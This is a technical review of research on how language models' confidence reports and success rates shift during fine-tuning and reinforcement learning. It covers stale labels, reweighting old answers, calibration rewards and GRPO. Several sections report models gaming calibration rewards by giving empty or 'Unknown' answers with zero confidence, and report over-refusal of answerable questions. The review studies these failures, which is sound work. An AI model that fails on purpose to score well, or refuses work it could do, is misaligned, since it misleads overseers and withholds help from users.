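At a single checkpoint, a model has a definite success rate once an evaluator has fixed the questions, settings and tools. She can estimate that rate as precisely as her budget allows. Later training doesn't make the measurement wrong, just as a car speeding up doesn't make an earlier speedometer reading wrong.

Calibration is also useful to people who don't know how the forecasts were made. In *Proper Calibeating*, Foster and Hart (2026) prove that forecasts calibrated under the Brier score are also calibrated under every other bounded proper scoring rule. They show that this is equivalent to having no regret, which means that in the long run, someone who acts on the forecasts could not have done better by consistently responding differently to some forecast value, whatever she stands to gain or lose. Their earlier paper describes a traveller who takes an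 umbrella whenever the forecast is above 70%. If the forecasts are calibrated, she can use the same rule in every city and on every visit. Likewise, a user could keep one rule for double-checking answers across model versions if each version were calibrated on the kind of questions she asks.

"The probability that I answer correctly" doesn't specify a version of the model. It most naturally refers to the checkpoint that produces the report, under its current settings. Training can't aim at exactly that checkpoint's success rate. Even when the trainer computes the target from the current model's own answers, as Finlay and colleagues did, the target describes pₜ(x), while the update produces a new checkpoint with a success rate of pₜ₊₁(x). This lag is harmless if one step changes the model little, but if the labels were collected before training, it grows to the length of the run. If the report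 itself influences the answer, the success rate also depends on the reported confidence c. There may then be several values of c that match the success rate they produce or, as with Oakes's version of nature, none.

The lag is a reason to measure each checkpoint again after training it, and that many calibrated states exist is a reason to specify accuracy separately. Neither makes same-checkpoint calibration ill defined. The objection is stronger against carried-forward calibration. A user who asks today whether a model will manage a task next month may be asking about a version that doesn't exist yet. That version's success rate will depend on data and decisions that the present model may have no information about.

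## How fast does a record of what the model can do go out of date?

How long a measured success rate stays accurate depends on how fast training changes the model. Li, Chen and Lu (2026), in *A Step Harder, Not a Step Too Far*, followed individual problems through a training run. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small open model, with GRPO on GSM8K, a set of school-level math word problems. They chose 1,495 of GSM8K's 7,473 training problems, with the same spread of difficulty as the whole set. They saved 14 checkpoints, six of them within the first 50 steps, and drew 32 answers to each chosen problem at every checkpoint.

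The average success rate rose from 65.5% to 79.8%. The order of the problems from easy to hard changed less, with a rank correlation of 0.81 between the starting and final orders (1 would mean an identical order and 0 no relation). But of the 270 problems that began as medium, with a success rate between 37.5% and 62.5%, only 56 were still medium at the end.

A model that kept reporting its exact starting success rates would have been underconfident by 14 points on average at the end of the run. It would still have ranked the problems fairly well, as learners did after practice in Koriat's memory experiments.

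### How much of the change is noise?

An estimate based on 32 answers has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/32), which is about 9 percentage points at a success rate of 50% and 5 points at 90%. Li, Chen and Lu report an average gap of 27.7 points between a problem's highest and lowest estimates during the run. But the highest and lowest of 14 independent estimates of the same number lie about 3.4 standard errors apart on average, so a problem whose true success rate stayed at 50% would show a gap of about 30 points. The table compares their main figures with rough calculations of what 14 tests of an unchanged model would give.

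| Figure | Reported | Expected from an unchanged model |
|---|---|---|
| Change in average success rate | +14.2 points | Less than 1 point either way |
| Rank correlation between start and end | 0.81 | A little below 1 |
| Medium problems still medium at the end | 21% | About 67% |
| Medium problems still medium after 100 steps | 59% | About 67% |
| Average gap between highest and lowest estimate | 27.7 points | 30 points at 50% success, 18 at 90% |
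| Problems whose success rate reversed direction | 53% | Most problems near 50% success |

The rise in the average clearly holds up under this check, because it is based on almost 48,000 answers at each checkpoint. The rank correlation holds up too, and since noise tends to lower such a correlation, the true one was probably higher than 0.81. The 67% figure for medium problems assumes that true success rates are spread evenly over the scale. Even if that assumption is only roughly right, noise can't explain why just 21% stayed medium.

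Neither the average gap nor the number of reversals is a reliable measure of change. Li, Chen and Lu counted a reversal when a success rate moved by at least 12.5 points in one direction and later by at least as much in the other. At a success rate of 50%, 12.5 points is one standard error of the difference between two estimates, so chance alone often produces such moves. When they doubled the threshold, the share of problems with a reversal fell from 53% to 5%.

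They also found that more than 80% of the problems that left their starting band later returned to it. A problem with a constant success rate of 50% would fall outside the medium band in 11% of tests. It would therefore have a 78% chance of leaving the band at least once in 13 further tests, and would usually return at the next test.

Their other figures suggest that real losses were small. From start to end, success rates changed by an average of 15.8 points in either direction, for an average net gain of 14.2 points. The falls therefore average less than one point per problem across all problems.

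The best control would be to test the same checkpoint twice. Li, Chen and Lu did this only for the average accuracy on a group of 128 problems, which reveals little about individual problems. Li, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Gradual Learning*, ran such a control on factual questions. They sorted them by whether a model answered correctly on all, some or none of ten attempts with differently worded prompts. When they tested an unchanged model twice, 78% of the "some" questions stayed in that group. After they fine-tuned Qwen2-7B on those questions, only 27% did.

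The same control shows that fine-tuning caused real forgetting. After fine-tuning, Qwen2-7B failed every attempt at 9% of the questions it had previously answered correctly on all ten attempts. This did not happen with any question when the unchanged model was tested again.

### When the record ages, and for which problems

In the run with 14 checkpoints, most of the turnover that noise can't explain came early. The share of medium problems that were still medium fell from 59% after 100 steps to 30% after 500, and then only to 21% by step 7,473. The model trained on each of the 7,473 problems once, one per step, so by step 500 it had seen only about 7% of them. Most of the medium problems must have changed because of what the model learned from other problems.

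A second experiment shows this more directly. Li, Chen and Lu measured every problem's success rate before training, then trained the model on the problems in a fixed order, from easiest to hardest. At six points they tested the model again on the next 500 problems it would train on.

| Training step | Average success rate recorded before training | Average success rate when tested again |
|---|---|---|
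| 1,000 | 95.3% | 98.0% |
| 2,500 | 85.2% | 94.2% |
| 3,500 | 75.3% | 83.8% |
| 4,500 | 61.0% | 72.8% |
| 5,500 | 39.9% | 55.7% |
| 6,500 | 13.6% | 15.4% |

The record was 16 points too low for fairly hard problems at step 5,500, but only 2 points too low for the hardest ones at step 6,500. A record's age is therefore a poor guide to its error. Very easy problems have little room to improve, and the model still mostly failed the hardest ones.

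A developer watching only the official test score would have had little warning of these gaps. Under ordinary GRPO, that score rose from 61.4% to a best value of 64.4%, averaged over three runs.

The outdated record was still useful for training. The fixed order reached a best test score of 65.2%, slightly above ordinary GRPO, while a schedule that kept measuring the problems and moved on to moderately hard ones reached 65.9%. An easy-to-hard schedule needs only the order of the problems by difficulty, which stays accurate longer than the success rates that a confidence report also needs.

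### Reusing old answers after the model has changed

A trainer can keep the record current by drawing new answers to every question, but this takes a lot of compute. In *DARE*, Zhou, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested estimates that need less compute while training Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with GRPO. They based separate estimates on the model's results on similar problems, its uncertainty about its next tokens, its past failure rate on the same problem, and its own stated probability of success. They compared each estimate with the share of correct answers among eight new ones.

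All the existing methods had average errors above 25 percentage points, and their errors began to grow after about 40 training steps. Two independent sets of eight new answers differed by about 17 points, so much of the measured error was noise. The 40-step figure doesn't apply to the GSM8K run because Zhou and colleagues used batches of 512, while Li, Chen and Lu used batches of 8.

Their own method, called *importance reweighting*, corrects old answers for the changes in the model since it wrote them. It works as follows:

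1. Whenever the model answers a problem during training, the trainer stores the answer, whether it was correct (z = 1 or 0), and the probability with which the model produced it.
2. Later, the trainer runs the stored text through the current model to find the probability that this model would produce the same answer. This takes much less computation than writing a new one.
3. Each stored answer k receives a weight, which is its current probability divided by its old probability: wₖ = π_now(k) / π_then(k).
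4. The estimated success rate is the weighted share of correct answers: p = Σ wₖzₖ / Σ wₖ.

Suppose the trainer has stored eight answers to a problem, four right and four wrong, so the old success rate was 50%. The current model is 1.5 times as likely as the old one to write each right answer and half as likely to write each wrong one. Weighting the answers by these ratios gives the right ones a total weight of 6 and the wrong ones a total weight of 2. The trainer can then estimate the new success rate as 6/8, or 75%, without generating new answers.

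The correction gives more weight to answers that the new model favours, because the old model's sample contains too few of them. It can't account for answers the old model never wrote. If training teaches the model a new way to solve a problem but every stored attempt failed, the estimated success rate stays at zero whatever the weights.

Long answers cause a second difficulty. An answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so small changes at each token can multiply into an enormous weight. Zhou and colleagues limit each weight to between about 1/55 and 55, which makes the estimate more stable but introduces some bias.

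They also compute an *effective sample size*, (Σ wₖ)² / Σ wₖ², which estimates how many equally weighted answers the sample is equivalent to. In the example it is 6.4 out of 8. If one answer had a weight of 50 and the other seven a weight of 1, it would be 1.3. If it is below 3, the method discards the stored answers and estimates the success rate from similar problems instead. In their test, 88.7% of the estimates passed this threshold.

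To compare the methods, Zhou and colleagues looked at which of 200 held-out problems each one rated as having a 50% chance of success, and measured how far the actual success rates were from 50%:

| Basis of the estimate | Average error in percentage points |
|---|---|
| None (random choice) | 37.2 |
| The model's own stated probability | 36.9 |
| Old answers, unweighted | 29.9 |
| Old answers, reweighted | 18.9 |
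| Eight new answers | 16.9 |

Reweighting removed most of the extra error from using old answers. Some of the gain may come from how the method handles problems with no usable answers, since the unweighted version assumed a 50% chance for problems without answers.

The model's own estimates were almost useless, but Zhou and colleagues hadn't trained it to give them. They asked the small mathematics model for a number in at most 32 tokens, before it worked on the problem. The result shows that a model can get better at solving problems without being able to state its chances of success, but leaves open whether training it to give estimates would have helped.

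### Does the network keep track of difficulty internally?

A model that can't state its chances might still carry information about them in its *activations*, the numbers that the network computes as it reads a question. Lugoloobi and Russell (2025), in *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are*, looked for such information with *linear probes*, simple formulas fitted to predict a label from the activations. They used two sets of mathematics problems with two kinds of difficulty label:

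| Problems | What the difficulty label measures |
|---|---|
| AMC, a mathematics competition | How often human contestants solved the problem |
| GSM8K | How often a collection of other language models solved the problem |

Across 60 models, the best probe for difficulty to humans reached a rank correlation of 0.88 with the true labels, and the best probe for difficulty to other models reached 0.58. Lugoloobi and Russell then trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with a variant of GRPO for 67 steps, and its accuracy on a separate test rose from 64.7% to a peak of 76.2%. They fitted new probes at each checkpoint. The probes for difficulty to humans held steady or improved, while those for difficulty to other models got worse, by up to half in some layers.

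Lugoloobi and Russell conclude that difficulty estimates based on models' performance become misaligned as a model improves. Their experiment doesn't fully support this, because neither set of labels measures the success rate of the model they were training. Both sets also stayed fixed throughout the run, so the results show how easily a probe could find the same two sets of numbers in a changing network. The two sets came from different problems, so the contrast may partly reflect the difference between competition problems and school problems. Lugoloobi and Russell also followed the probes through only one run of this model.

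Testing whether the network tracks its own changing ability would require labels from each checkpoint's own answers. The classifier that Yang and colleagues trained on internal activations predicted a model's own success rate, but that model was no longer changing. Fitting new probes at every checkpoint also doesn't show whether a probe fitted early in training would still work later.

### Training on out-of-date labels

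An outdated record does more harm when it becomes the training target. This can happen when developers teach a model to say "I don't know", which is in effect a confidence report with only two values. In the usual method, they ask the starting model every training question, keep the correct answer as the target where the model gets it right, and replace the target with "I don't know" where it gets it wrong. They then fine-tune the model on both kinds of example.

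The labels reflect what the model could answer before fine-tuning, but fine-tuning changes what it can answer. Halfway through, the model may have learned to answer a question it couldn't answer at the start, while the question's *stale label* still trains it to refuse.

Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2024) proposed in *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice* that stale labels are one cause of *over-refusal*, in which a model declines questions it could have answered correctly. They cite earlier results by Cheng and others in which refusal training cut accuracy by more than a third, from 45.05% to 28.57% on the trivia questions of TriviaQA and from 24.65% to 15.93% on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries.

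Zhu and colleagues named a second cause, which is unrelated to changes in the model. The model can represent two questions in nearly the same way even though it gets one right and the other wrong. When it is then trained to answer the first and refuse the second, it may learn to refuse both.

To measure how much fine-tuning changes a model's knowledge, researchers fine-tuned LLaMA3-8B-Instruct on 1,000 questions it already answered correctly, a method they call *rehearsal training*. They then retested it on the whole set. Before the training, the model gave the right option a probability below 50% on 5,175 questions from MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions. After it, that probability had risen on 3,571 of them, or 69%.

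This percentage overstates the number of stale labels because it counts every rise, including one from 20% to 21%, which wouldn't make "I don't know" a wrong label. On TriviaQA, where Zhu and colleagues counted correct answers among ten samples, only 12% of the questions that started below 50% improved. Both figures describe the effect of the rehearsal, since Zhu and colleagues didn't measure the changes during the refusal training itself.

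Their remedy, CRaFT, uses the rehearsal to predict which labels will go out of date and tries to leave those questions out of the training set, without changing any labels. It keeps an "unknown" question only if the model became worse at it during the rehearsal. From the remaining questions, it selects the known ones on which the model is most certain and the unknown ones on which it is least certain. The developers then return to the starting model and fine-tune it on this selection.

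The results for LLaMA3-8B-Instruct on MMLU show what this achieved. Refusals are the remainder after right and wrong answers:

| Training | Right | Wrong | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.8% | 33.1% | almost 0% |
| Usual refusal training | 63.9% | 21.6% | 14.5% |
| Usual training without questions that improved in rehearsal | 62.1% | 18.4% | 19.5% |
| Full CRaFT | 53.3% | 9.6% | 37.1% |

CRaFT more than halved the wrong answers compared with the usual training, but the model also refused more often and gave slightly fewer right answers. Zhu and colleagues count this as an improvement because their combined score heavily rewards avoiding errors, but CRaFT does not seem to cure over-refusal. If stale labels had been the main reason for unnecessary refusals, removing the questions that improved should have produced more right answers. The number of right answers also fell in their other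 three tests on the same kinds of questions as in training. The experiments show that fine-tuning changes what a model knows, but they give only weak evidence that stale labels cause much over-refusal.

### Do newer methods still use the starting model's labels?

In *Purging the Gray Zone*, An, Lou and colleagues (2026) label each question by whether the starting model answers it correctly. They fit a linear probe to separate known from unknown questions and apply it to a second set of questions. They then fine-tune the model only on the quarter of that second set that lies farthest from the probe's dividing line.

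An and colleagues wanted to remove unreliable labels, such as those from lucky guesses. Choosing questions far from the line could also reduce staleness, because they would need a larger change to cross it. On TriviaQA, Qwen3-8B scored 77.6 out of 100 for balancing answers and refusals when trained on the farthest quarter of questions, and 73.2 when trained on the nearest quarter. It scored 76.2 under a simpler rule that kept only questions it had got right every time or wrong every time in ten attempts. An and colleagues didn't measure which questions changed sides during fine-tuning, so it's unclear how much of the benefit came from avoiding stale labels.

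The evaluation also relies on the starting model. An and colleagues count a refusal as correct if the starting model got the question wrong. Their scoring table has no entry for a question that the starting model got wrong but the fine-tuned model answers correctly. A model can therefore get credit for refusing a question it learned to answer during fine-tuning.

CalibSFT, a method for fine-tuning models to report their confidence, also takes its targets from the starting model. A numerical target goes out of date more easily than a refusal label. If the model's success rate on a question rises from 10% to 40%, "I don't know" may still be a reasonable answer, but a confidence target of 10% is 30 points too low.

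Current labels, like those Finlay and colleagues used, are easier to obtain in reinforcement learning because the model already answers the questions during training. It doesn't do this in supervised fine-tuning, so the developer has to pause and test it again. If she has kept the starting model's sampled answers and their probabilities, she could also reweight those answers partway through training, as Zhou and colleagues did, and replace the old targets without generating new answers.

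## What does one reward for both accuracy and calibration favour?

Damani and colleagues trained a model's confidence reports on its current answers, and rewarded correct answers at the same time, in a method called *RLCR* (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards). The model reasons, answers, writes a short analysis of what could be wrong, and reports its confidence c. The whole output then earns

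R = z − (c − z)²

where z is again 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The first term rewards accuracy, and the second is the Brier penalty.

| Reported confidence | Reward for a right answer | Reward for a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | −0.25 |
| 1 | 1 | −1 |

At zero confidence, a right answer earns no more than a wrong one. Several of the problems below start from that row.

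### What the theorem guarantees

Damani and colleagues assume that each answer the model could give has some fixed probability of being right. They prove that, whichever answer the model gives, the expected reward is highest when the reported confidence equals that probability. They also prove that, when confidence is reported this way, the answer most likely to be right has the highest expected reward. A model therefore can't gain by choosing an answer sure to be wrong and reporting zero confidence in it.

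The first result holds for any proper scoring rule. The second also requires that, if the reward is λz − S(c, z), where S is the penalty for miscalibration, S(p, 1) − S(p, 0) does not exceed λ for any probability p. For the squared error, this difference is (1 − p)² − p² = 1 − 2p, which has a maximum of 1 at p = 0, so RLCR, with λ = 1, only just meets the condition.

Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, extend the result to rewards in which the bonus for a right answer also depends on the reported confidence. For a proper reward that favours confidence in right answers and penalizes it in wrong ones, their test is whether, as confidence approaches zero, a right answer still earns at least as much as a wrong one.

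Both results identify the outputs with the highest expected reward. Neither shows that training will find them.

### Accuracy and calibration in the RLCR experiments

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions. They removed one of the two paragraphs needed for the answer from a third of the questions, and both from another third, so that the model would often have good reason to be unsure. In a separate run, they trained it on 15,000 mathematics problems. The table compares RLCR with ordinary RLVR, which rewards only correctness.

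| Test | Reward | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| HotpotQA | RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 |
| Six other datasets, after HotpotQA training | Correctness only | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Six other datasets, after HotpotQA training | RLCR | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |
| Mathematics | Correctness only | 72.9% | 0.26 | 0.47 |
| Mathematics | RLCR | 72.7% | 0.10 | 0.67 |
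| Five other datasets, after mathematics training | Correctness only | 52.5% | 0.49 | 0.52 |
| Five other datasets, after mathematics training | RLCR | 50.9% | 0.25 | 0.60 |

The HotpotQA test has 1,000 questions, so a difference of 0.9 points in accuracy is within sampling error. Calibration improved everywhere, but on unfamiliar kinds of questions the reports were still off by more than 20 points on average.

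The reward accounted for more of the improvement in calibration than the written analysis did. On HotpotQA, the RLCR model's ECE was 0.09 without the analysis, compared with 0.34 for the correctness-only model with one. With OLMo-2-7B as the starting model, RLCR reduced the ECE from 0.38 to 0.09 and accuracy from 61.7% to 61.3%. With Qwen3-8B, the ECE fell only from 0.36 to 0.23.

Other groups have rerun the method with mixed results for accuracy. Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on a set of mathematics problems and found an average accuracy of 65.3% with RLCR and 64.2% with RLVR, while ECE was 0.14 with RLCR and 0.32 with RLVR. Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, used the same model and training problems and found an average accuracy over five mathematics tests of 56.5% with RLCR and 57.4% with RLVR. On one test, the 2024 AIME competition, accuracy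 was 32.8% with RLCR and 40.0% with RLVR, but the gap amounts to only about two of the test's 30 problems. Accuracy was also 5 and 3 points lower with RLCR on two sets of programming problems. Ma and colleagues attribute such losses to a conflict between the gradients for accuracy and calibration.

### The pull on the report and the pull on success

A single question shows how the reward acts on a model that hasn't yet reached the optimum. Suppose the model reports the same confidence c whichever answer it samples, and its success rate is p. Its expected reward is then

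E[R] = p[1 − (1 − c)²] − (1 − p)c² = 2cp − c²

Tan and colleagues give a general formula that includes this as a special case. Its two partial derivatives show how much the reward rises if the report or the success rate goes up a little:

∂E[R]/∂c = 2(p − c)

∂E[R]/∂p = 2c

The derivative with respect to reported confidence pushes the report towards the success rate, as intended. The derivative with respect to the success rate shows how much the expected reward rises as the model succeeds more often. Under a reward for correctness alone, this derivative is always 1. Under RLCR, it depends on the reported confidence. It is 1.8 at a confidence of 0.9 but only 0.1 at 0.05, so the model has little pressure to improve on questions it expects to get wrong.

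This effect remains even when the model is honest. A model that reports its true success rate, p, earns p² on average, so raising p from 85% to 95% adds 0.18 to its reward, while raising it from 5% to 15% adds 0.02. A correctness-only reward would rise by 0.10 in both cases.

This preference for questions the model can already mostly solve is an inference from the formula, and experiments so far show little sign of it. Tan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with the RLCR reward and split their tests by difficulty. On DeepMath, a set of mathematics problems, accuracy on both easy and hard problems was about 2 points lower than with a correctness-only reward. On HotpotQA with missing paragraphs, it was 0.7 points lower on hard questions and 0.4 points higher on easy ones.

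One reason may be that, in practice, a model's reported confidence varies with its answer. Suppose a model usually fails a question but reports 50% confidence on the rare right answer and 5% on the wrong ones. The right answer then earns 0.75 more reward than a wrong one, compared with 0.10 more if every report were 5%. The reward therefore still strongly favours right answers when the model can recognize them. A model can also get better at one question by training on others, as happened in the GSM8K run that Li, Chen and Lu followed.

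The formula also overstates how strongly the reward pulls on the reported confidence, because a model learns only from the confidence values it samples. Wang and colleagues prove that the gradient for each value is proportional to the probability of sampling it. Suppose the success rate is 30%, and the model reports 95% in 99 of 100 attempts and 30% in the other one. The gradient towards 30% is then about 25 times weaker than if the model reported each value half the time. In three models that Wang and colleagues examined before reinforcement learning, fewer than 5% of responses had a reported confidence below 50%.

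### What GRPO changes

GRPO usually divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which changes how strongly training favours correct answers. If every output in a group reports the same confidence c, right answers earn exactly 2c more than wrong ones, but the standard deviation is also proportional to 2c, so the division cancels that factor. One right answer among four gets the same advantage whether all four report 5% or 95%, and it would get that advantage under a correctness-only reward too. The only exception is when every output reports exactly zero, because all the rewards are then equal and the question contributes nothing.

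This division would restore the pressure on written-off questions, but neither Damani and colleagues nor Tan and colleagues used it in training. In *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, Bereket and Leskovec (2025) found that the division can make a model's reported probabilities badly overconfident. They used a logarithmic score to train a very simple model to predict yes-or-no outcomes in 20 categories, each with its own fixed probability of "yes". With the division, the model reported 1% for every category whose probability was below one half and 99% for those above it. Its ECE was 0.24, compared with 0.002 without the division. When they trained Qwen3-4B to predict the results of gene-editing experiments, the ECE was 0.29 with the division and 0.04 without it.

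The bias arises because all the outputs in a group are scored against the same outcome. Suppose an event happens 80% of the time and the model's predictions range from 75% to 95%. When the event happens, the predictions receive similar rewards, so the standard deviation is small and dividing by it magnifies the advantage of the highest predictions. When the event doesn't happen, the rewards differ widely, so dividing by the larger standard deviation shrinks the penalty for the highest predictions. The model becomes more confident, which makes the imbalance worse.

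When a model reports confidence in its own answers, one group can contain both right and wrong answers, which then share a standard deviation. The mechanism Bereket and Leskovec describe therefore applies directly only to groups whose answers are all right or all wrong. A trainer must still choose between dividing rewards by their standard deviation, which may distort the reported confidence, and using a reward that gives little weight to progress on hard questions.

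### When admitted failure pays better than competence

Damani and colleagues also took a model that had finished RLVR and trained it further on the Brier score alone, with no accuracy term in the reward. Its accuracy and Brier score both fell to zero because it learned to give empty or trivial answers with a reported confidence of 0%.

A model in training can change its success rate, p. The penalty that remains for an honest model, p(1 − p), is zero if the model always succeeds, but also if it always fails, which is much easier to learn.

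Theorists had already studied forecasters who can affect the outcome they predict. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) shows that proper scoring rules can reward experts for manipulating the world with their predictions. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) shows that when predictions affect outcomes, the best-scoring prediction generally differs from what the expert believes. The forecasters in these papers change the outcome through their predictions, whereas a language model can change it more directly because it also writes the answer.

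A reward for correctness removes the incentive to fail only if it is large enough. Let w be the weight on the calibration term, so that R = z − w(c − z)². An honest model then earns on average

p − wp(1 − p)

| Success rate p | w = 1/3 | w = 1 | w = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.15 | 0.04 | −0.12 |
| 0.5 | 0.42 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.75 | 0.64 | 0.48 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

At w = 2, an honest model that solves 20% of its attempts earns −0.12, while one that always fails and reports zero confidence earns 0. The derivative of the expression with respect to p is 1 − w + 2wp, which is smallest at p = 0, where it equals 1 − w. So w must be at most 1 to ensure that a higher success rate always earns a higher reward. Above that limit, certain failure earns more than any nonzero success rate below (w − 1)/w. Tan and colleagues reach the same limit, which also follows from Damani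 and colleagues' condition.

The logarithmic score fails at full weight. It adds ln c to the reward for a right answer and ln(1 − c) to the reward for a wrong one, so an honest model earns

p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

The expected reward is −0.30 at a success rate of 20% and −0.19 at 50%. According to Tan and colleagues, certain failure earns a higher reward than any success rate below about 65%. No smaller weight is completely safe, because the penalty for a right answer grows without limit as the reported confidence approaches zero. But with a weight of about 0.19, the reward discourages success only at success rates below 1 in 203, and they found no sign of deliberate failure at that weight.

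### Do models learn to fail on purpose?

Tan and colleagues tested these predictions with Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. The table shows its accuracy after training on each of two datasets:

| Reward | DeepMath, easy | DeepMath, hard | HotpotQA with missing paragraphs, easy | HotpotQA with missing paragraphs, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 53.1% | 41.9% | 62.7% | 21.0% |
| RLCR (w = 1) | 51.1% | 39.8% | 63.2% | 20.3% |
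| Squared error with w = 2 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 53.0% | 9.6% |
| Logarithmic score at full weight | 0.0% | 0.0% | 20.2% | 2.0% |

On HotpotQA, the unsafe rewards did the most relative damage on the hard questions, where admitting failure is most attractive. In some cases the model answered "Unknown" with zero confidence. A trainer who watched only overall accuracy could miss the damage if accuracy rose on other questions.

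Unsafe rewards don't always produce this behaviour. On another mathematics dataset, BigMath, the model solved 31.9% of the hard problems after training with w = 2 and 32.3% after training for correctness alone. Damani and colleagues also had mixed results with the logarithmic score. In an artificial task of guessing the next draw from an unknown distribution over five options, the model soon gave an invalid answer almost every time, but on HotpotQA it kept an accuracy of 59.5%.

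A possible explanation is that overconfidence protects the model at first. If the reported confidence c doesn't depend on the answer, then by the earlier calculation a correct answer earns 1 − w + 2wc more reward than a wrong one at weight w. At w = 2 this difference is 4c − 1, which is positive as long as c is above 25%. A model that starts out reporting 90% on everything therefore has a strong incentive to succeed. The incentive reverses only if its reports on a question fall below 25% before it has learned to solve it. Neither group tested this explanation, and it leaves open why DeepMath collapsed completely while BigMath didn't.

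Even a weight of exactly 1 can go wrong in practice. Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Dichotomy*, trained agents that use a search engine to answer questions. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-3B on Natural Questions:

| Reward | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 43.1% | 0.528 | 0.519 | 0.600 |
| w = 1 | 22.3% | 0.091 | 0.091 | 0.941 |
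| w = 1/3 | 44.5% | 0.307 | 0.313 | 0.677 |

A very crude policy would also produce the figures for w = 1, which look like excellent self-knowledge. A model would have exactly the same accuracy, ECE, Brier score and AUROC if it reported 100% on 31% of the questions and got 71% of those right, and reported 0% on the rest and got them all wrong. If that is what happened, the agent had given up on more than two thirds of the questions, including many it could have answered.

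Xuan and colleagues attribute the loss of accuracy to the overlap at zero confidence, where a right answer earns no more than a wrong one. Once a model always reports 0% on a question, getting that question right no longer raises its reward. The model could still learn to solve it if it sampled a right answer together with a higher confidence, but this may happen too rarely. Accuracy didn't always fall, since Qwen2.5-7B became more accurate on Natural Questions at w = 1, although it lost 6 points on HotpotQA.

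With a weight of w = 1/3, the rewards for right and wrong answers at zero confidence differ by 2/3, and accuracy recovered. But the lower weight shrinks the gradient of the expected reward with respect to reported confidence, which is 2w(p − c), and the ECE was more than three times as high as at w = 1.

Xuan and colleagues preferred their own reward, which gives at least 1 for any right answer and at most 0 for any wrong one. Training with it gave an accuracy of 45.5% and an ECE of 0.303. If its two calibration terms have the same strength β, it is algebraically equivalent, apart from scale, to a weight of w = β/(1 + β), which is always below 1. If their strengths differ, the reward is no longer proper, so the best report differs from the true probability.

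### How far the report lags behind a rising success rate

A safe weight still leaves the report chasing a moving target. A simple model, offered as an illustration and not taken from the literature, gives the size of the delay. Suppose the success rate rises by r at every training step, and the report closes a share b of the gap between them:

pₜ₊₁ = pₜ + r

cₜ₊₁ = cₜ + b(pₜ − cₜ)

A constant share is a natural assumption because the pull on the report, 2(p − c), is proportional to the gap. Writing gₜ for the gap pₜ − cₜ and subtracting the second equation from the first gives

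gₜ₊₁ = (1 − b)gₜ + r

The gap stops changing when bg = r, so the report settles r/b below the success rate. With r = 0.002 and b = 0.05, the model gains 0.2 percentage points per step and ends up underconfident by 4 points. Starting from perfect calibration, the gap takes about 60 steps to reach 95% of that size. If the success rate stops rising, the gap shrinks by 5% per step towards zero.

In Ma and colleagues' RLVR run, average accuracy on their mathematics tests rose by 11 points in about 120 steps, which suggests that a realistic value for r is roughly 0.09 points per step. At b = 0.05 the lag would be about 2 points, too small to matter for most purposes. If the report closed only 0.5% of the gap at each step, it would be about 8 points behind by the end of the run. Nobody seems to have measured b, and it probably varies between questions, since it depends on how often the model samples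 reports near the right value.

Most models start out overconfident, which initially hides the lag. With r = 0.002 and b = 0.05, a model that begins 50 points too confident would stay overconfident for about 50 steps before becoming underconfident. The lag model also assumes that only the calibration reward changes the model's reported confidence, which is doubtful because models often become more confident under RLVR without being rewarded for it.

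Damani and colleagues suggest that training calibration while the model's ability changes could even be useful, since a model that must keep adjusting its reports to its growing ability may learn a more general way of judging its answers. In a comparison that fits this idea, they took a model that had already finished RLVR and trained only its analysis and confidence report, leaving the reasoning and answer out of the update. Accuracy stayed at 62.0%, but the ECE on HotpotQA was 0.08 and the AUROC 0.53, compared with 0.03 and 0.69 for RLCR. They also suggest that a model fresh from RLVR may vary its outputs too little to be a good starting point for further training. The experiment can't separate the two explanations.

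## Do confidence reports keep up with accuracy in real training runs?

Training on correctness alone usually leaves models overconfident. Lag can't explain this, because reports that only lagged behind a rising success rate would leave a model underconfident. When Ma and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO and no reward for calibration, its average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and the variance of its confidence fell from 0.006 to about 0.001.

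They also found that overconfidence grew, with *positive calibration error* (PCE) rising from 0.312 to 0.362. PCE resembles ECE but covers only the bins in which confidence exceeds accuracy. These figures match those they list for confidence computed from the model's token probabilities, averaged over five mathematics tests. For the confidence that the model wrote after its answers, PCE fell from 0.426 to 0.363.

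Wang and colleagues also measured Qwen3-8B's written confidence reports before and after training on correctness alone, as did *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (Fan, Gao and colleagues, 2026). The last column of the table adds ECE to accuracy. The average reported confidence can't exceed this sum, and equals it if the model is overconfident in every bin.

| Experiment and tests | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Upper limit on average report |
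|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues, mathematics | 46.4% → 57.4% | 0.435 → 0.372 | 0.61 → 0.53 | 89.9% → 94.6% |
| Wang and colleagues, mathematics | 59.3% → 64.2% | 0.344 → 0.315 | 0.72 → 0.73 | 93.7% → 95.7% |
| Wang and colleagues, general questions after mathematics training | 45.4% → 43.9% | 0.469 → 0.515 | 0.66 → 0.64 | 92.3% → 95.4% |
| Fan and colleagues, mathematics | 43.9% → 70.6% | 0.472 → 0.199 | 0.64 → 0.78 | 91.1% → 90.5% |
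| Fan and colleagues, programming | 45.5% → 58.1% | 0.418 → 0.182 | 0.69 → 0.75 | 87.3% → 76.3% |

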